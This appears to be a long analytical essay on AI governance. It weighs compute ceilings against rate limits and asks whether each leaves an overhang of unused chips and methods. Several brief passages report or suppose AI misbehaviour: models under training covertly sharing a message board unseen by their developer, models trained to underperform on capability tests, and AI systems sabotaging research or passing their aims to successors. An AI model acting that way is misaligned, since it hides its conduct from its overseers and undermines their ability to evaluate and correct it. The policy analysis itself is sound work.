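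Money is another source of delay. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that investors won't pay for a thousandfold increase in compute at once, because they can't tell whether it will earn a return. They are more likely to fund a tenfold increase, see how the resulting products sell, and then decide on the next. Each step also takes longer to build than the last. Buying tens of thousands of chips takes about half a year, building a large data centre takes one to two years, and building a new leading-edge chip factory takes four to five. Epoch AI's best guess is that every tenfold increase adds about a year between planning a project and releasing the model. At its 2025 growth rate, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but the longer lead times would delay this until about 2035.

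These delays limit what accumulates more than they slow its release. If companies build data centres during a ceiling and use them to serve customers, the construction time has already passed when the ceiling ends. But investors who wait for the results of one step before funding the next would learn nothing about larger models while the ceiling held, so they might not pay for those data centres. Building times also vary. A project the size of xAI's Colossus data centre usually takes one to two years, but xAI finished it in 122 days.

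### If AI systems do the engineering

Most of these reasons assume that people do the work. If the first model trained after the ceiling were an Automated Coder or better, a shortage of engineers would matter much less, because a company could run many thousands of copies of the model. The copies could solve most of the technical problems of larger training runs, build the tools and design the experiments. Investors' caution would no longer matter for chips that companies already had, although new factories would still take years unless robots sped up construction.

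Data would remain a problem, but a smaller one than it first appears. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) points out that better software means getting the same capability from less compute and less data, and that researchers can reuse the same data in many experiments. It identifies two difficulties that automation would not remove. Companies now improve their data partly by paying human experts to demonstrate their skills, which no longer helps once AI systems are better than the experts. AI systems also understand today's methods well because people have written so much about them, but nobody will have written about a method an AI has just invented. Forethought expects both problems to slow progress but not to stop it from accelerating.

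A more serious obstacle is that some new methods work well only in larger models. Forethought thinks this could stop AI research from accelerating if training compute stayed fixed. Just after a ceiling ends, however, developers can scale up as far as the overhang allows, so this obstacle would matter only after they had used up the overhang.

Training time is harder to avoid, because even a very capable AI researcher has to wait for the next model. Forethought modelled an AI research feedback loop that starts when AI systems take over all the research and AI algorithms are doubling in efficiency every month. Without retraining, the loop lasts five months. If the first training run takes 100 days and each improvement has to go through retraining, the loop lasts 16 months and is unlikely to last less than ten. With a first run of 30 days, it lasts ten months. A separate calculation, which assumes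 that developers have been shortening their training runs as research sped up, gives a delay of only about 20%. The first calculation is closer to what would happen after a ceiling ends abruptly, since developers would have had less reason to shorten runs they weren't allowed to do.

But that calculation leaves out the overhang, because it assumes the developer has only the chips that trained its first model. With ten times as many, the developer might cut a 100-day training run to ten days, if it could divide the work among them. Some improvements need no retraining, such as better tools or ways of running the same model more efficiently, and Forethought acknowledges that these could allow a much faster takeoff. Its warning that a single secret project could reach superintelligence "within a week" depends on such improvements or on very short training runs, and nobody has shown that either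 would be enough. Sixteen months, though, is already close to the one-year limit that the forum post set for an overhang to do serious harm, and the chips left by a long ceiling would shorten that time.

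## The case that a rate limit avoids the jump

A small overhang can do little damage, however quickly developers could use it. Advocates of rate limits want to keep the overhang small by letting capability rise slowly but continuously. Developers then use part of each year's new chips and methods as they arrive, so less is left over when the rule ends. Regulators, customers and safety researchers also get practice with slightly weaker AI systems before each new generation arrives, so they never have to cope with several generations at once.

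### Learning from each step

In 2023, OpenAI used the argument from gradual exposure to explain why it released its models early. It said a gradual transition gives people time to try the systems, adapt the economy and pass regulation while the stakes are fairly low. OpenAI thought planning without real-world experience was very difficult, since most expert predictions about AI had been wrong. It also said its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models.

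This argument supports early release, but doesn't by itself support a rate limit. If AI progress is slow enough without a limit, society still gets gradual exposure. A limit matters if progress becomes too fast to learn from, and OpenAI expected the last stages of the transition to be quick. It suggested that leading developers might one day agree to limit the growth of training compute. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* describes an organisation through which the world could slow frontier development when necessary, so that safety and society can keep up.

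Gradual release is also different from gradual development. In 2019 OpenAI temporarily withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 and published only a smaller one. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*, the company now considers this too cautious. Miles Brundage, its former head of policy research, replies that the staged release was already an example of learning step by step. Either way, OpenAI was slowing public access to a model it had already built.

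People learn from exposure to AI models only if they notice what the models do. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Zvi says that models OpenAI was training shared what amounted to a message board for months, and that the company found out only after the attack on Hugging Face. A slower pace would have helped only if someone had been looking at what the models were doing.

Experience can also make developers too confident. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, MIT economists Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) analyse technologies whose harms are rare but extreme, such as a pandemic or a market crash. Each step without a disaster makes the developer a little more optimistic, just enough to continue, although a regulator with the same beliefs would stop. They call this "weak optimism" and show that a tax on development can lead to arbitrarily bad results when developers are weakly optimistic. A hard limit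 prevents this because the developer has to stop however confident it has become.

### The speed-limit model

In that 2024 paper, the developer learns only by taking the technology further. The best policy is a fixed fee and a hard quota, and a regulator who is also learning should change the quota only when its own beliefs change. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) adds waiting as a second way to learn. Scaling up a technology produces information about its effects but risks scaling up something dangerous. Waiting may also produce information, but it delays the benefits. Learning some facts requires both, such as a side effect that appears only after a large system has been running long enough.

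In the model, a developer chooses a technology level at each date and can never lower it. The technology is either good or bad, and nobody knows which. Higher levels increase society's gains if it is good and society's losses if it is bad. The developer is more willing to gamble than society, because it gets an outsized share of the gains or doesn't bear all of the harm. It also knows at least as much as the regulator, who doesn't know what the developer will learn.

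The regulator may tax development, subsidise it or ban it beyond some point. Koh and Sanguanmoo look for the policy with the best guarantee, meaning the highest expected payoff for society in the worst case. Their answer is an adaptive speed limit, which the regulator sets in two steps:

1. It works out the path it would choose if it controlled the technology itself and had only its own information. The path is a series of levels L₁ ≤ L₂ ≤ … ≤ L_T that maximises society's expected payoff over all dates, with later payoffs discounted.
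2. At each date t, it lets the developer choose any level up to L_t without tax and forbids anything higher.

The limit is adaptive because each L_t depends on what the regulator has learned by then.

A small example shows why waiting can be worth the benefits lost in the meantime. Suppose a technology has a 60% chance of being good and there are two years to consider. At full scale, society gains 10 a year if the technology is good and loses 10 a year if it is bad. The developer receives all of the gain but suffers only half of the loss. If everyone waits a year, they will learn whether the technology is good and can scale it up only if it is.

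| Expected payoff over two years | Scale up now | Wait a year |
|---|---|---|
| Society | 4 | 6 |
| Developer | 8 | 6 |

Scaling up now has a positive expected payoff for society, but waiting is better because it keeps the option of never scaling up. Economists call this benefit of waiting option value, and it exists because nobody can undo the decision to scale up. The developer would rather scale up now, so the regulator sets the limit at zero for the first year and raises it in the second if the news is good.

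Suppose the developer has private information that makes it less optimistic. With these payoffs, it will wait if it puts the chance of a good technology below 50%, while society would want it to wait if it puts that chance below 67%. So whenever the developer chooses to wait, society would want that too, and the regulator only has to stop the developer from going too fast.

The first theorem, which says that the adaptive speed limit gives the best possible guarantee, follows the same logic. No policy can guarantee more than the regulator would achieve by controlling the technology itself, because the developer might know nothing that the regulator doesn't. The speed limit never does worse than that, because a developer at the limit is doing what the regulator would do, and a developer below it has a reason to hold back that applies at least as strongly to society. The guarantee also holds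 if the regulator is unsure how willing the developer is to take risks.

The second theorem is about whether the regulator will stick to its policy. Other policies give the same guarantee as the adaptive speed limit, for example by rewarding a developer for moving up to the limit. But a regulator who had promised such a reward would later do better to cancel it, because a developer responds more readily to bad news without the reward. If there are finitely many technology levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only policy that both gives the best guarantee and never gives the regulator a reason to replace it.

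This partly answers the worry that governments wouldn't keep to a schedule for lifting a pause. A regulator that cares only about society's payoff will keep to the speed limit without binding itself in advance. The theorem doesn't cover a government that gives in to companies or fears a foreign rival, because the model has one regulator, one developer and no other countries.

### What the model leaves out

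Despite its name, the speed limit is a series of dated ceilings. L_t caps the level at date t, regardless of the developer's earlier level. If the limits for four years are 1, 2, 3 and 4, a developer that stays at level 1 for three years may jump to level 4 in the fourth. A law against rising more than one level a year would limit it to level 2 that year.

A constant series of limits also fits the definition, since each limit only has to be at least as high as the one before. If the regulator keeps learning that the technology is dangerous, the best speed limit may never rise, and then it is a ceiling. The theorems therefore show that limits are better than taxes, but not that a rising limit is better than a fixed one.

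The model also does not include a stock of unused chips or methods. Without a rule, the developer could choose any level on the first day, so keeping the limit low for ten years allows no larger a jump than keeping it low for one. Society's payoff at each date depends on the level of the technology and on whether it is good, but not on how quickly the developer reached that level, so moving up faster can be worse only because people have had less time to learn.

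The paper therefore supports the argument from gradual exposure but cannot show whether a rate limit avoids an overhang. How fast the best limit rises depends on how much the regulator expects to learn. In the example, a regulator who expected to learn nothing in the first year would allow the developer to scale up at once, because waiting would give society a payoff of 2 instead of 4.

Koh and Sanguanmoo extend the model to cases where waiting also gives people time to make a bad technology safe, and both theorems still hold. They assume that making the technology safe is no easier at higher levels of the technology than at lower ones. OpenAI's experience with its most capable models suggests that AI safety research, at least, is easier at higher levels. If so, time at a low level is worth less than the extended model implies.

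With hindsight, they consider the 2023 call for a pause premature, because more powerful systems did no significant harm and people learned a great deal from them. They wrote this in June 2026, a month before the attack on Hugging Face. They also leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them.

### Limiting the share of compute spent on capabilities

Practical proposals restrict something that auditors can check. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed several rules for American companies. Two of them would slow AI research without stopping it, and the project recommends adopting only one of the two.

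The first rule would require each company to use at least 70% of its compute to run models for outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that it publishes, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. Regulators would struggle to tell safety research from capabilities research. Publication makes the safety share easier to police because a company that used it for capabilities research would pay the whole cost and share the results with its competitors.

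Publication might lead companies to avoid using their best methods in safety experiments, for fear of giving them away. The AI Futures Project would therefore start with a safety share of about 5%, allow some exceptions to publication, and raise the share once the arrangement worked. Companies could also exploit the customer share by selling computing to an outside firm that used it to generate training data and sold the data back. To prevent this, companies would have to agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on their customers' data.

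A fixed share slows progress without stopping it because the total keeps growing. Suppose a company has been spending half of its compute on capabilities. The rule cuts this to 5%, but the AI Futures Project assumes that published safety research helps capabilities as much as another 5% would, so the company has in effect 10%. Suppose also that its total compute grows fivefold a year, which is about the rate the project expects for the world's stock of AI chips until 2033. (According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, OpenAI and Anthropic have been growing faster than the world total.)

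| Year | Total compute | For capabilities, no rule | For capabilities, with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50 | 10 |
| 1 | 500 | 250 | 50 |
| 2 | 2,500 | 1,250 | 250 |
| 3 | 12,500 | 6,250 | 1,250 |

After the initial cut, compute for capabilities grows as fast as before but stays one year behind where it would have been. The lag is shorter if the company was using less than half of its compute for capabilities at the start. Outsiders can only estimate that share, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) does for five large developers.

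### Most of the extra time comes early

The AI Futures Project has a serious objection to its own rule. A constant share gains most of its extra time while AI systems are still fairly weak, but the project thinks time is more valuable later, when systems are close to superhuman. Going too fast is more dangerous then, and the systems could help with safety research and governance.

The growth equation for AI research shows how uneven the effect can be. If λ is 0.7, cutting research compute fivefold initially makes research about three times slower. Suppose an accelerating takeoff would pass through four stages lasting 8, 4, 2 and 1 months without the rule, and the company's compute grows fivefold a year either way.

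| Stage | Months without the rule | Months with the rule | Months gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 15.9 | 7.9 |
| 2 | 4 | 5.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 2 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.2 | 0.2 |

The rule adds about ten months, and nearly eight of them come in the first stage. By the last stage, the company has so many more chips that the rule hardly slows it, and the most dangerous month lasts only about six days longer. Real takeoffs won't follow the equation this neatly, but any rule that cuts compute by a constant factor while the total grows quickly will have a similar effect.

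But the shares need not stay constant. The AI Futures Project wants the government to measure capabilities and adjust the shares in response. To slow the later stages, a regulator would have to keep reducing the share for capabilities, which is harder than setting it once. Companies might also train their models to do badly on the tests, although the project thinks auditors could detect this.

The other reply is that extra time at low capability is useful. If a company can't stop rivals from stealing its models or training their own on its outputs, a delay at that stage leaves rivals with less to copy. The company can also use the time to improve its security before it has more dangerous models to protect.

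### Doing AI research only with older models

Under the second rule, companies may use an AI system for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. They could still train newer models and sell them to the public. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days works the same way but is much shorter.

This rule becomes stricter as progress speeds up. When effective compute grows by one order of magnitude a year, a nine-month-old model is about three-quarters of an order of magnitude behind the newest. If progress were ten times as fast, it would be seven and a half orders of magnitude behind. The rule also sets a minimum time for each cycle of the AI research feedback loop, because a new model can't help build its successors for nine months, however many chips the company has.

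In the AI Futures Project's modelling, progress under a rate limit is faster than under the compute shares at low capability levels and slower at high ones. The project thinks a good limit on the risk each company runs would use time better than either rule, but such a limit depends much more on the judgement of the people who assess the risk.

The older-model rule also fits the argument from gradual exposure well. The public could use each model before the company used it for research, so outsiders would have a chance to find its faults first. It would also take longer for AI systems to become capable of sabotaging research or training the next model to share their own aims. People who doubt that AI research will speed up have less reason to object, because the rule would do little harm if they were right.

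A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's proposal worried that capabilities would build up without real-world feedback on whether the models were safe. Public use would provide some of that feedback, but nobody would see how a new model behaved as an AI researcher until it was nine months old. Exceptions for testing and safety research would help, if companies didn't abuse them. The reader also pointed out that it is hard to say when training ends. If a company keeps improving a model after its main training run, the nine months could start when that run ends or restart with every update.

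Both rules also need auditors whom companies can't turn away. As an example of the access it has in mind, the AI Futures Project cites what Anthropic has given METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Another reader noted that Anthropic grants this access voluntarily and could withdraw it if an audit threatened to delay training. A third thought that a new law and the rules under it would take four to six years, which could be too late if the Automated Coder arrives between 2027 and 2030, as the project's members expect. Congress has sometimes acted within days in an emergency, but a rate limit that begins only after an emergency gives people less time to learn from weaker systems.

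Pacing could still leave an overhang, and the AI Futures Project doesn't claim otherwise. Under the first rule, the chips that serve customers could go back to capabilities research when the rule ended. Under the second, companies would have up to nine months' worth of newer models ready to use for research. The project worries less about the overhang from rules within the United States, because it thinks they could gain at most about a year before China caught up. An international agreement could last for years or even decades, so far more compute could accumulate under it.

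## Whether a rate limit only postpones the same overhang

Critics of rate limits say that holding progress below the trend pace only postpones the jump a ceiling would cause. The blogger felipecalerof, in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, prefers slowing down to pausing but accepts much of this criticism. On this view, the two are degrees of the same braking, and an overhang builds up under both. Simple arithmetic with illustrative figures shows how far the critics are right.

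### Equal delays leave equal overhangs

Let potential mean the effective compute of the best model developers could build, in orders of magnitude above its level when the rule begins. Suppose potential grows at the trend pace, g orders of magnitude a year, and the rule lets the best actual model improve by p a year. (The letter r would suit the permitted pace, but it already stands for the strength of Forethought's feedback loop.) After T years,

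overhang = gT − pT = (g − p)T

Under a ceiling, p is zero and the overhang is gT.

Without the rule, developers would have reached the level pT after only pT/g years. Under the rule they need T years, so

delay = T − pT/g = (g − p)T/g

The overhang is therefore g times the delay, whatever the value of p. Two rules that delay AI by the same amount leave the same overhang when they end.

Suppose the training compute available to developers grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency grows threefold. Potential then grows 15-fold a year, or about 1.18 orders of magnitude.

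| Rule | Years in force | Delay at the end, in years | Overhang, in orders of magnitude | Overhang as a factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 58 |
| Half the trend pace | 3 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 58 |
| Ceiling | 3 | 3 | 3.5 | 3,375 |
| Half the trend pace | 6 | 3 | 3.5 | 3,375 |

After three years, the limit at half the trend pace has left half as much overhang as a ceiling, but it has also gained half as much time. It must last six years to gain three, and by then its overhang is as large as the ceiling's was after three years. The two rules therefore leave the same overhang per year of delay. If the purpose of the rule is to gain time, the critics are right to compare them on that basis rather than over the same number of years.

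The same relation holds for an actual proposal. *The 0.2 OOMs/year target*, a forum post from spring 2023, called for the largest training runs to grow by no more than 0.2 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year until 2050. The trend at the time was about 0.5. According to the post, ten years of growth at the trend pace would take 25 years under the limit, a delay of 15 years. If growth would otherwise have stayed on trend, the overhang after those 25 years would be 7.5 orders of magnitude, the same as a 15-year ceiling would leave.

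That proposal would have begun as a ceiling, because GPT-4 was already larger than anything its limits would allow before March 2029. The limits start from the largest training run of 2022, so that nobody could gain a looser limit by dragging out the negotiations. One commenter doubted that developers without a model of GPT-4's size would agree to stay behind for six years.

Conversely, a ceiling on training compute works as a rate limit on effective compute, because developers can still apply better methods. In the example, effective compute would rise by 0.48 orders of magnitude a year, about 40% of the trend pace. Three years under the ceiling would cause a 1.8-year delay and leave 2.1 orders of magnitude of unused chips, which is again g times the delay.

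### Who could break the rule

A larger overhang also increases the number of people who could break the rule. When it reaches 3.5 orders of magnitude, anyone who knows the best methods and has 1/3,375 of the leading developer's computing power can match the best legal model. felipecalerof, like Forethought, thinks a larger overhang makes a breach easier and more tempting.

Gan's companion paper *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) makes a related point about a pause between two rival countries. If compute keeps growing during the pause, a country that secretly resumes development can reach the frozen frontier sooner, even though the capability gap hasn't changed. The other country then has less time to respond.

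At equal delay, outsiders need the same fraction of the leader's computing power to reach the best legal model under either rule, even though a rate limit lets that model keep improving. The two rules differ in where a jump would begin. Someone who broke the three-year ceiling at its end could go from the starting level to 3.5 orders of magnitude above it, while someone who broke the half-pace limit after six years could go from 3.5 to 7.1. The second jump would lead to a far more capable system, but the world would have had six years to gain experience with the levels up to 3.5.

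### When an overhang drains

An overhang shrinks only while permitted capability grows faster than potential capability. If the three-year ceiling ends with a gradual ramp and potential still grows by 1.18 orders of magnitude a year, the ramp must allow more than 1.18 orders of magnitude a year for the overhang to shrink.

| Permitted pace after the ceiling | Change in overhang per year | Years to clear 3.5 orders of magnitude |
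|---|---|---|
| Half the trend pace | +0.59 | never |
| The trend pace | 0 | never |
| 1.5 times the trend pace | −0.59 | 6 |
| Twice the trend pace | −1.18 | 3 |
| Four times the trend pace | −3.53 | 1 |

Twice the trend pace means a 225-fold increase in effective compute each year. After three years at that pace, the best model's effective compute is seven orders of magnitude above its level when the ceiling began, which is the level it would have reached after six years without any rule. The ramp spreads the jump over three years, but developers still make up the whole delay.

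This supports Nora Belrose's objection to lifting a pause gradually. A government that thought the trend pace was too fast must allow even faster progress to clear the overhang. Otherwise, it must keep some limit in force for as long as potential keeps growing.

AI Impacts advises anyone who designs a ceiling to think about what will follow it, and suggests that a gradually rising ceiling may be better than one that ends all at once. If the ceiling rises at the trend pace, capability grows as fast as it did before the rule but stays three years behind the trend. The overhang stays at 3.5 orders of magnitude, and capability doesn't jump unless the rule fails.

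Developers could use the spare chips for something else in the meantime. Gan calculates that if a developer's compute quadruples in a year, the developer could repeat its original path a year late with only an eighth of its compute on capabilities research, instead of half. The rest could go to safety research or to customers. But the developer could move those chips back to capabilities research if the rule lapsed.

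### Permanent limits and potential that levels off

A permanent rate limit never has to end in a jump, but it might fail unexpectedly and release the overhang. In the example, the overhang grows by 0.59 orders of magnitude a year under the half-pace limit and by 1.18 under a ceiling, so a failure at any given date would release less under the rate limit.

Potential can't grow 15-fold a year forever. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that after AI matched top human experts, software might still improve by about 12 orders of magnitude and chip technology by about 6. Making more chips, using energy captured on Earth, might add about 5 more, for a total of about 23 orders of magnitude. These estimates are very uncertain.

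Suppose the half-pace limit begins at that point and never ends. Chips reach their limits after 16 years and methods after 25. The overhang peaks at about nine orders of magnitude when chips stop improving, because better methods alone add only 0.48 orders of magnitude a year, less than the 0.59 the rule permits. It then shrinks, reaching zero 39 years after the limit begins. Under a permanent ceiling it would stay at 23 orders of magnitude.

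So a permanent rate limit, unlike a permanent ceiling, can eventually remove the overhang it causes. felipecalerof suggests letting the cap on training runs rise slowly until physical constraints make larger runs infeasible. The difficulty is getting through the decades before that. When the overhang peaks, someone with a billionth of the leading developer's computing power could match the best legal model, and it is hard to see how any government could enforce a limit then.

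Growth in training compute could also slow much earlier for a financial reason. *Why I’m in favor of immediate action in compute governance* (Gloor, 2023) distinguishes two phases. During the "ramp-up", training compute grows both because hardware gets cheaper and because developers spend more on each run. Once developers are spending as much as they are willing to, compute grows little faster than the price of hardware falls. A commenter on *The 0.2 OOMs/year target*, who had the same pattern in mind, wanted a limit slightly above Moore's law (the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years) so that the gap would slowly close. Growth at exactly the pace of hardware would leave a constant overhang that somebody could exploit.

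The post's limit of 0.2 orders of magnitude a year meets this condition, since Moore's law corresponds to about 0.15. But the gap would close very slowly. If training compute could have grown by 0.5 orders of magnitude a year for ten years from 2022, and by 0.15 a year after that, the overhang would reach three orders of magnitude by 2032. It would then shrink by only 0.05 a year, the difference between the two rates, and take another 60 years to clear. More than two orders of magnitude would remain when the target expired in 2050.

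Even that is optimistic, because it counts only hardware. The post suggests measuring training runs in a way that also counts major improvements in methods. If methods improved threefold a year, potential would grow by about 0.63 orders of magnitude a year even after spending levelled off, and training runs limited to growth of 0.2 orders of magnitude a year would never catch up.

Gloor draws a different conclusion from the two phases. If AI that transforms the world arrives during the ramp-up, developers will have plenty of room to increase their spending, whether or not there was an earlier restriction. Slowing down now would then delay that AI but only slightly change the speed of the later takeoff. The formulas above omit this existing room for more spending because they start with an overhang of zero.

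### If research and investment respond to the rule

The equal-delay result assumes that potential grows at the same pace under every rule. It probably wouldn't, because better AI systems speed up research and attract money. These two effects push the overhang in opposite directions.

Under a ceiling, researchers are helped by the same AI systems throughout. Under a rate limit, the systems improve and help more each year, so potential grows faster. Suppose each order of magnitude of permitted progress makes research on methods 20% faster than it was at the start. A three-year ceiling still leaves an overhang of 3.5 orders of magnitude. The half-pace limit now takes about 5.4 years to cause a three-year delay, because the unrestricted path has also sped up, and by then the overhang is 4.0 orders of magnitude. A stronger feedback loop would widen the gap between the two rules.

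The rate limit also has to last longer to gain the same delay, which gives slower kinds of feedback time to take effect. Forethought points out that better AI can improve software within months, but that improvements to chip design take many months to reach finished chips, and new factories take years. A three-year ceiling may end before AI has done much for chip production, even if the permitted systems are good enough to help, whereas AI that improves steadily under a six-year rate limit could do much more.

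Lower investment in chips could make the overhang smaller. Suppose the growth of chips, in orders of magnitude a year, falls in proportion to the permitted pace, so that a ceiling stops it and the half-pace limit halves it, while methods still improve threefold a year. The three-year ceiling then leaves an overhang of 1.4 orders of magnitude, all from methods, and the half-pace limit leaves the same amount after six years. Both are much smaller than g times the delay.

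The two rules match here only because chip growth falls in proportion to the pace of progress. Investors might instead keep paying for new data centres as long as models improved at all, and lose interest only when progress stopped. In that case, the half-pace limit would still leave an overhang of 3.5 orders of magnitude after six years, compared with 1.4 under the ceiling. The rate limit would then leave a larger overhang than the ceiling, although its advocates expect it to leave a smaller one.

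felipecalerof expects the effect on investment to depend on how long the rule lasts. A six-month pause would leave a six-month overhang, but during a five-year restriction chip makers would improve more slowly, because they learn by producing in large numbers. The blogger isn't confident of this, partly because a chip shortage might keep the factories busy anyway.

### How the rules spend the time

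Two rules can cause the same delay and leave the same overhang but allow very different amounts of time at each level of capability. In the original example, a three-year ceiling followed by three years of growth at the trend pace reaches the same point as six years of growth at half that pace.

| Rule | Years at the starting level | Years for each order of magnitude up to 3.5 | Level after six years | Overhang after six years |
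|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-year ceiling, then the trend pace | 3 | 0.85 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Half the trend pace throughout | 0 | 1.7 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Three-year ceiling, then no limit and immediate catch-up | 3 | almost none | 7.1 | 0 |

For felipecalerof, this is the main reason to prefer a rate limit. Like the AI Futures Project, the blogger values extra time most when AI is approaching the dangerous level, and calls this stage a "critical window". If that window is the third order of magnitude above the start, the half-pace limit gives people 1.7 years in it. With a ceiling at the starting level, they get 0.85 years if progress resumes at the trend pace after the ceiling is lifted, the same as with no rule. If developers instead catch up at once, they pass through the window almost immediately.

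A ceiling in the right place would do better than any of these. If developers progressed at the trend pace for the first two orders of magnitude and then stopped for three years, people would have 3.85 years in the window for the same three-year delay. But governments would have to know where the window was, and felipecalerof thinks they might not recognise it even while in it. If regulators can tighten or loosen a limit as evidence arrives, a mistake about where the window is does less harm.

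The blogger accepts that a pause could still be right if preparation needed more time than any slowdown could provide, or if there were no warning signs as AI approached a dangerous level. A long stay in the window also gives thieves more time to steal a model and criminals more time to misuse it. And people may run out of useful things to learn from the systems they have, and would then need more capable ones to learn more.

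One reason Gloor gives for slowing down before the window is that methods keep improving, so restrictions on compute can't hold AI there indefinitely. Gloor also thinks that slowing down too late can't be corrected, while slowing down too early might do little harm. This is a good argument for starting early, but only if the restriction lasts, because in the example a ceiling that ends before the window adds no time within it.

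Gan shows that extra time at a high level can be harmful if nobody uses it well. In Gan's model, F is the capability of the best AI system. It runs from 0 for the Automated Coder to 1 for AI that outperforms top human experts at almost everything. If safety research achieves nothing, the total danger over that period is

H = ∫ h(F) t′(F) dF + ∫ k(F) dF

Here h(F) is the danger per month of operating a system at level F, and t′(F) is the number of months developers spend there per unit of capability. The danger of each further advance is k(F), which doesn't depend on speed. A slower pace therefore increases only the first term.

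Gan compares two rules that delay no milestone by more than a year. One cuts the share of compute for capabilities research from 50% to 7.7%, which slows every stage. If safety research achieves nothing, this rule raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points from a starting value of 75%, which Gan takes from the AI Futures Project. The other rule is a one-year pause at the start, when the systems are least dangerous. It lowers the probability by 4.7 points, because the chips gained during the pause let developers pass through the dangerous levels faster. A pause that begins after the thirteenth month raises the probability.

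In this case the overhang makes the world safer, but only because Gan assumes that a faster advance is no more dangerous per step. People who worry about overhang would reject that assumption. If safety research does work, the benefit of having more time for it can outweigh the added exposure. Gan tests ten ways it might work, and in all of them limiting the research share lowers the probability of catastrophe, by 15 to 71 percentage points. An early one-year pause that moves the freed compute to safety research lowers it by 21 to 68 points.

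People may also learn more under a rate limit than under a ceiling. At any date before the rules end, the rate limit has let the technology advance further, so in Koh and Sanguanmoo's model people know at least as much about it, though they have taken a greater risk to find out.

But in the model, the first two schedules in the table are equally informative after six years, because both have reached the same level by then. The model doesn't distinguish between studying one generation of AI systems for three years and studying several generations for less than two years each. Koh and Sanguanmoo do allow for the possibility that results at a higher level change how people interpret what they saw at a lower one. For example, a strange behaviour in a weak system might make sense only after researchers have seen what it leads to in a stronger one. Under a ceiling at the starting level, researchers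 could study the weak system for three years without finding out what the behaviour leads to.

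## Whether chips keep accumulating while a ceiling holds

Hardware accumulates under a ceiling only if someone keeps buying chips that nobody may use to train a better model. Those chips add to a jump in capability only if developers can get them when the ceiling is lifted and use them for training or AI research. Most of the worked examples so far assumed that computing power grows fivefold a year. The computing power used in the largest training runs has grown at that rate, but the world's supply of chips has grown more slowly.

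### Better chips and more money

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard updated in November, tracks both rates. The last two rows of the table split the growth in chip sales into better chips and extra spending.

| | Growth per year | Orders of magnitude per year |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of leading language models | 5 times | 0.70 |
| Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5 times | 0.40 |
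| Part due to better chips for the same money | 1.49 times | 0.17 |
| Part due to more money | about 1.7 times | 0.23 |

Higher spending therefore accounts for somewhat more than half of the growth. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release* separately found that capital spending by five large technology companies had grown by 70% a year, which agrees with the implied rise in spending. Pilz and colleagues reported in 2025 that the performance of the largest clusters, groups of chips that can work on one job, had also grown by a factor of 2.5 a year, according to the Superintelligence newsletter item *AI supercomputers double their performance every 9 months*. The number of chips in a leading cluster grew by a factor of 1.6 a year, and faster chips supplied the rest.

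Chips improve unevenly. Epoch AI found that a dollar bought only about 6% more performance a year until mid-2024, then roughly twice as much each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. A new generation might therefore arrive in full during a one-year ceiling, or not at all.

Training compute has grown faster than chip sales partly because developers have trained for longer and given each run a larger share of the available chips. Neither trend can continue for long. Epoch AI estimates that training runs have been getting 1.4 times longer each year and will reach about nine months, the longest that makes economic sense, around 2027. The share of chips can grow more, because the five best-equipped developers probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. But once they have most of it, training compute can't grow much faster than the stock of chips.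 If a ceiling lasted several years, hardware would therefore accumulate at closer to 0.4 than 0.7 orders of magnitude a year.

That weakens Forethought's warning about Plan A. The warning relied on the AI Futures Project's forecast that the world's stock would grow a hundredfold in three years, but at 2.5 times a year it would grow only 16-fold. By the project's rule that ten times the compute makes a software explosion five times faster, the explosion would be about 7 times faster instead of 25. The forecast requires faster growth than today's, though it may still prove right because AI could speed up chip production by the 2030s.

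### Whether investors would keep paying

Capital spending is still rising. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). The companies plan to spend $720–740 billion in 2026 and more in 2027. These figures include buildings as well as chips. At Google, servers and networking equipment made up about 65% of spending on technical infrastructure.

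Revenue from existing models would pay for some of this under a ceiling. Customers already want more computing than they can get. Models read and write text in fragments called tokens. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports estimates that the number of tokens the world can process grows three- to fourfold a year, while demand grows about tenfold. Steve Newman describes the same shortage in *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (Second Thoughts, May 2026). Rental prices for Nvidia's four-year-old H100 chips had been falling, as expected for ageing hardware, but then began to rise sharply.

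A developer that could no longer train better models would have more chips to serve its customers. OpenAI divided its 2025 compute about equally between research and serving users, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), so it could roughly double the compute serving users by giving up research. If demand kept growing tenfold a year and supply three- or fourfold, customers would absorb that extra capacity in about eight months.

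But demand might not keep growing that fast. Newman attributes the shortage to AI agents, which can work for hours on a single request, and agents became useful largely because models improved. If models stopped improving, demand would grow only as more people adopted the existing ones or found new uses for them. That growth could last for years, since many companies have hardly begun to use agents, but it would eventually slow.

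Competition would also reduce what developers could charge. Open-weight models, which anyone may download and run, were about four months behind the best closed models in mid-2026, and would soon catch up under a ceiling that applied to everyone. Epoch AI has suggested that companies would struggle to hold a market advantage at a fixed level of capability. Chip owners have less to fear from this than model developers. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Cloud providers can earn money by running anyone's model, and if cheap models led people to use AI more, some chip owners might gain.

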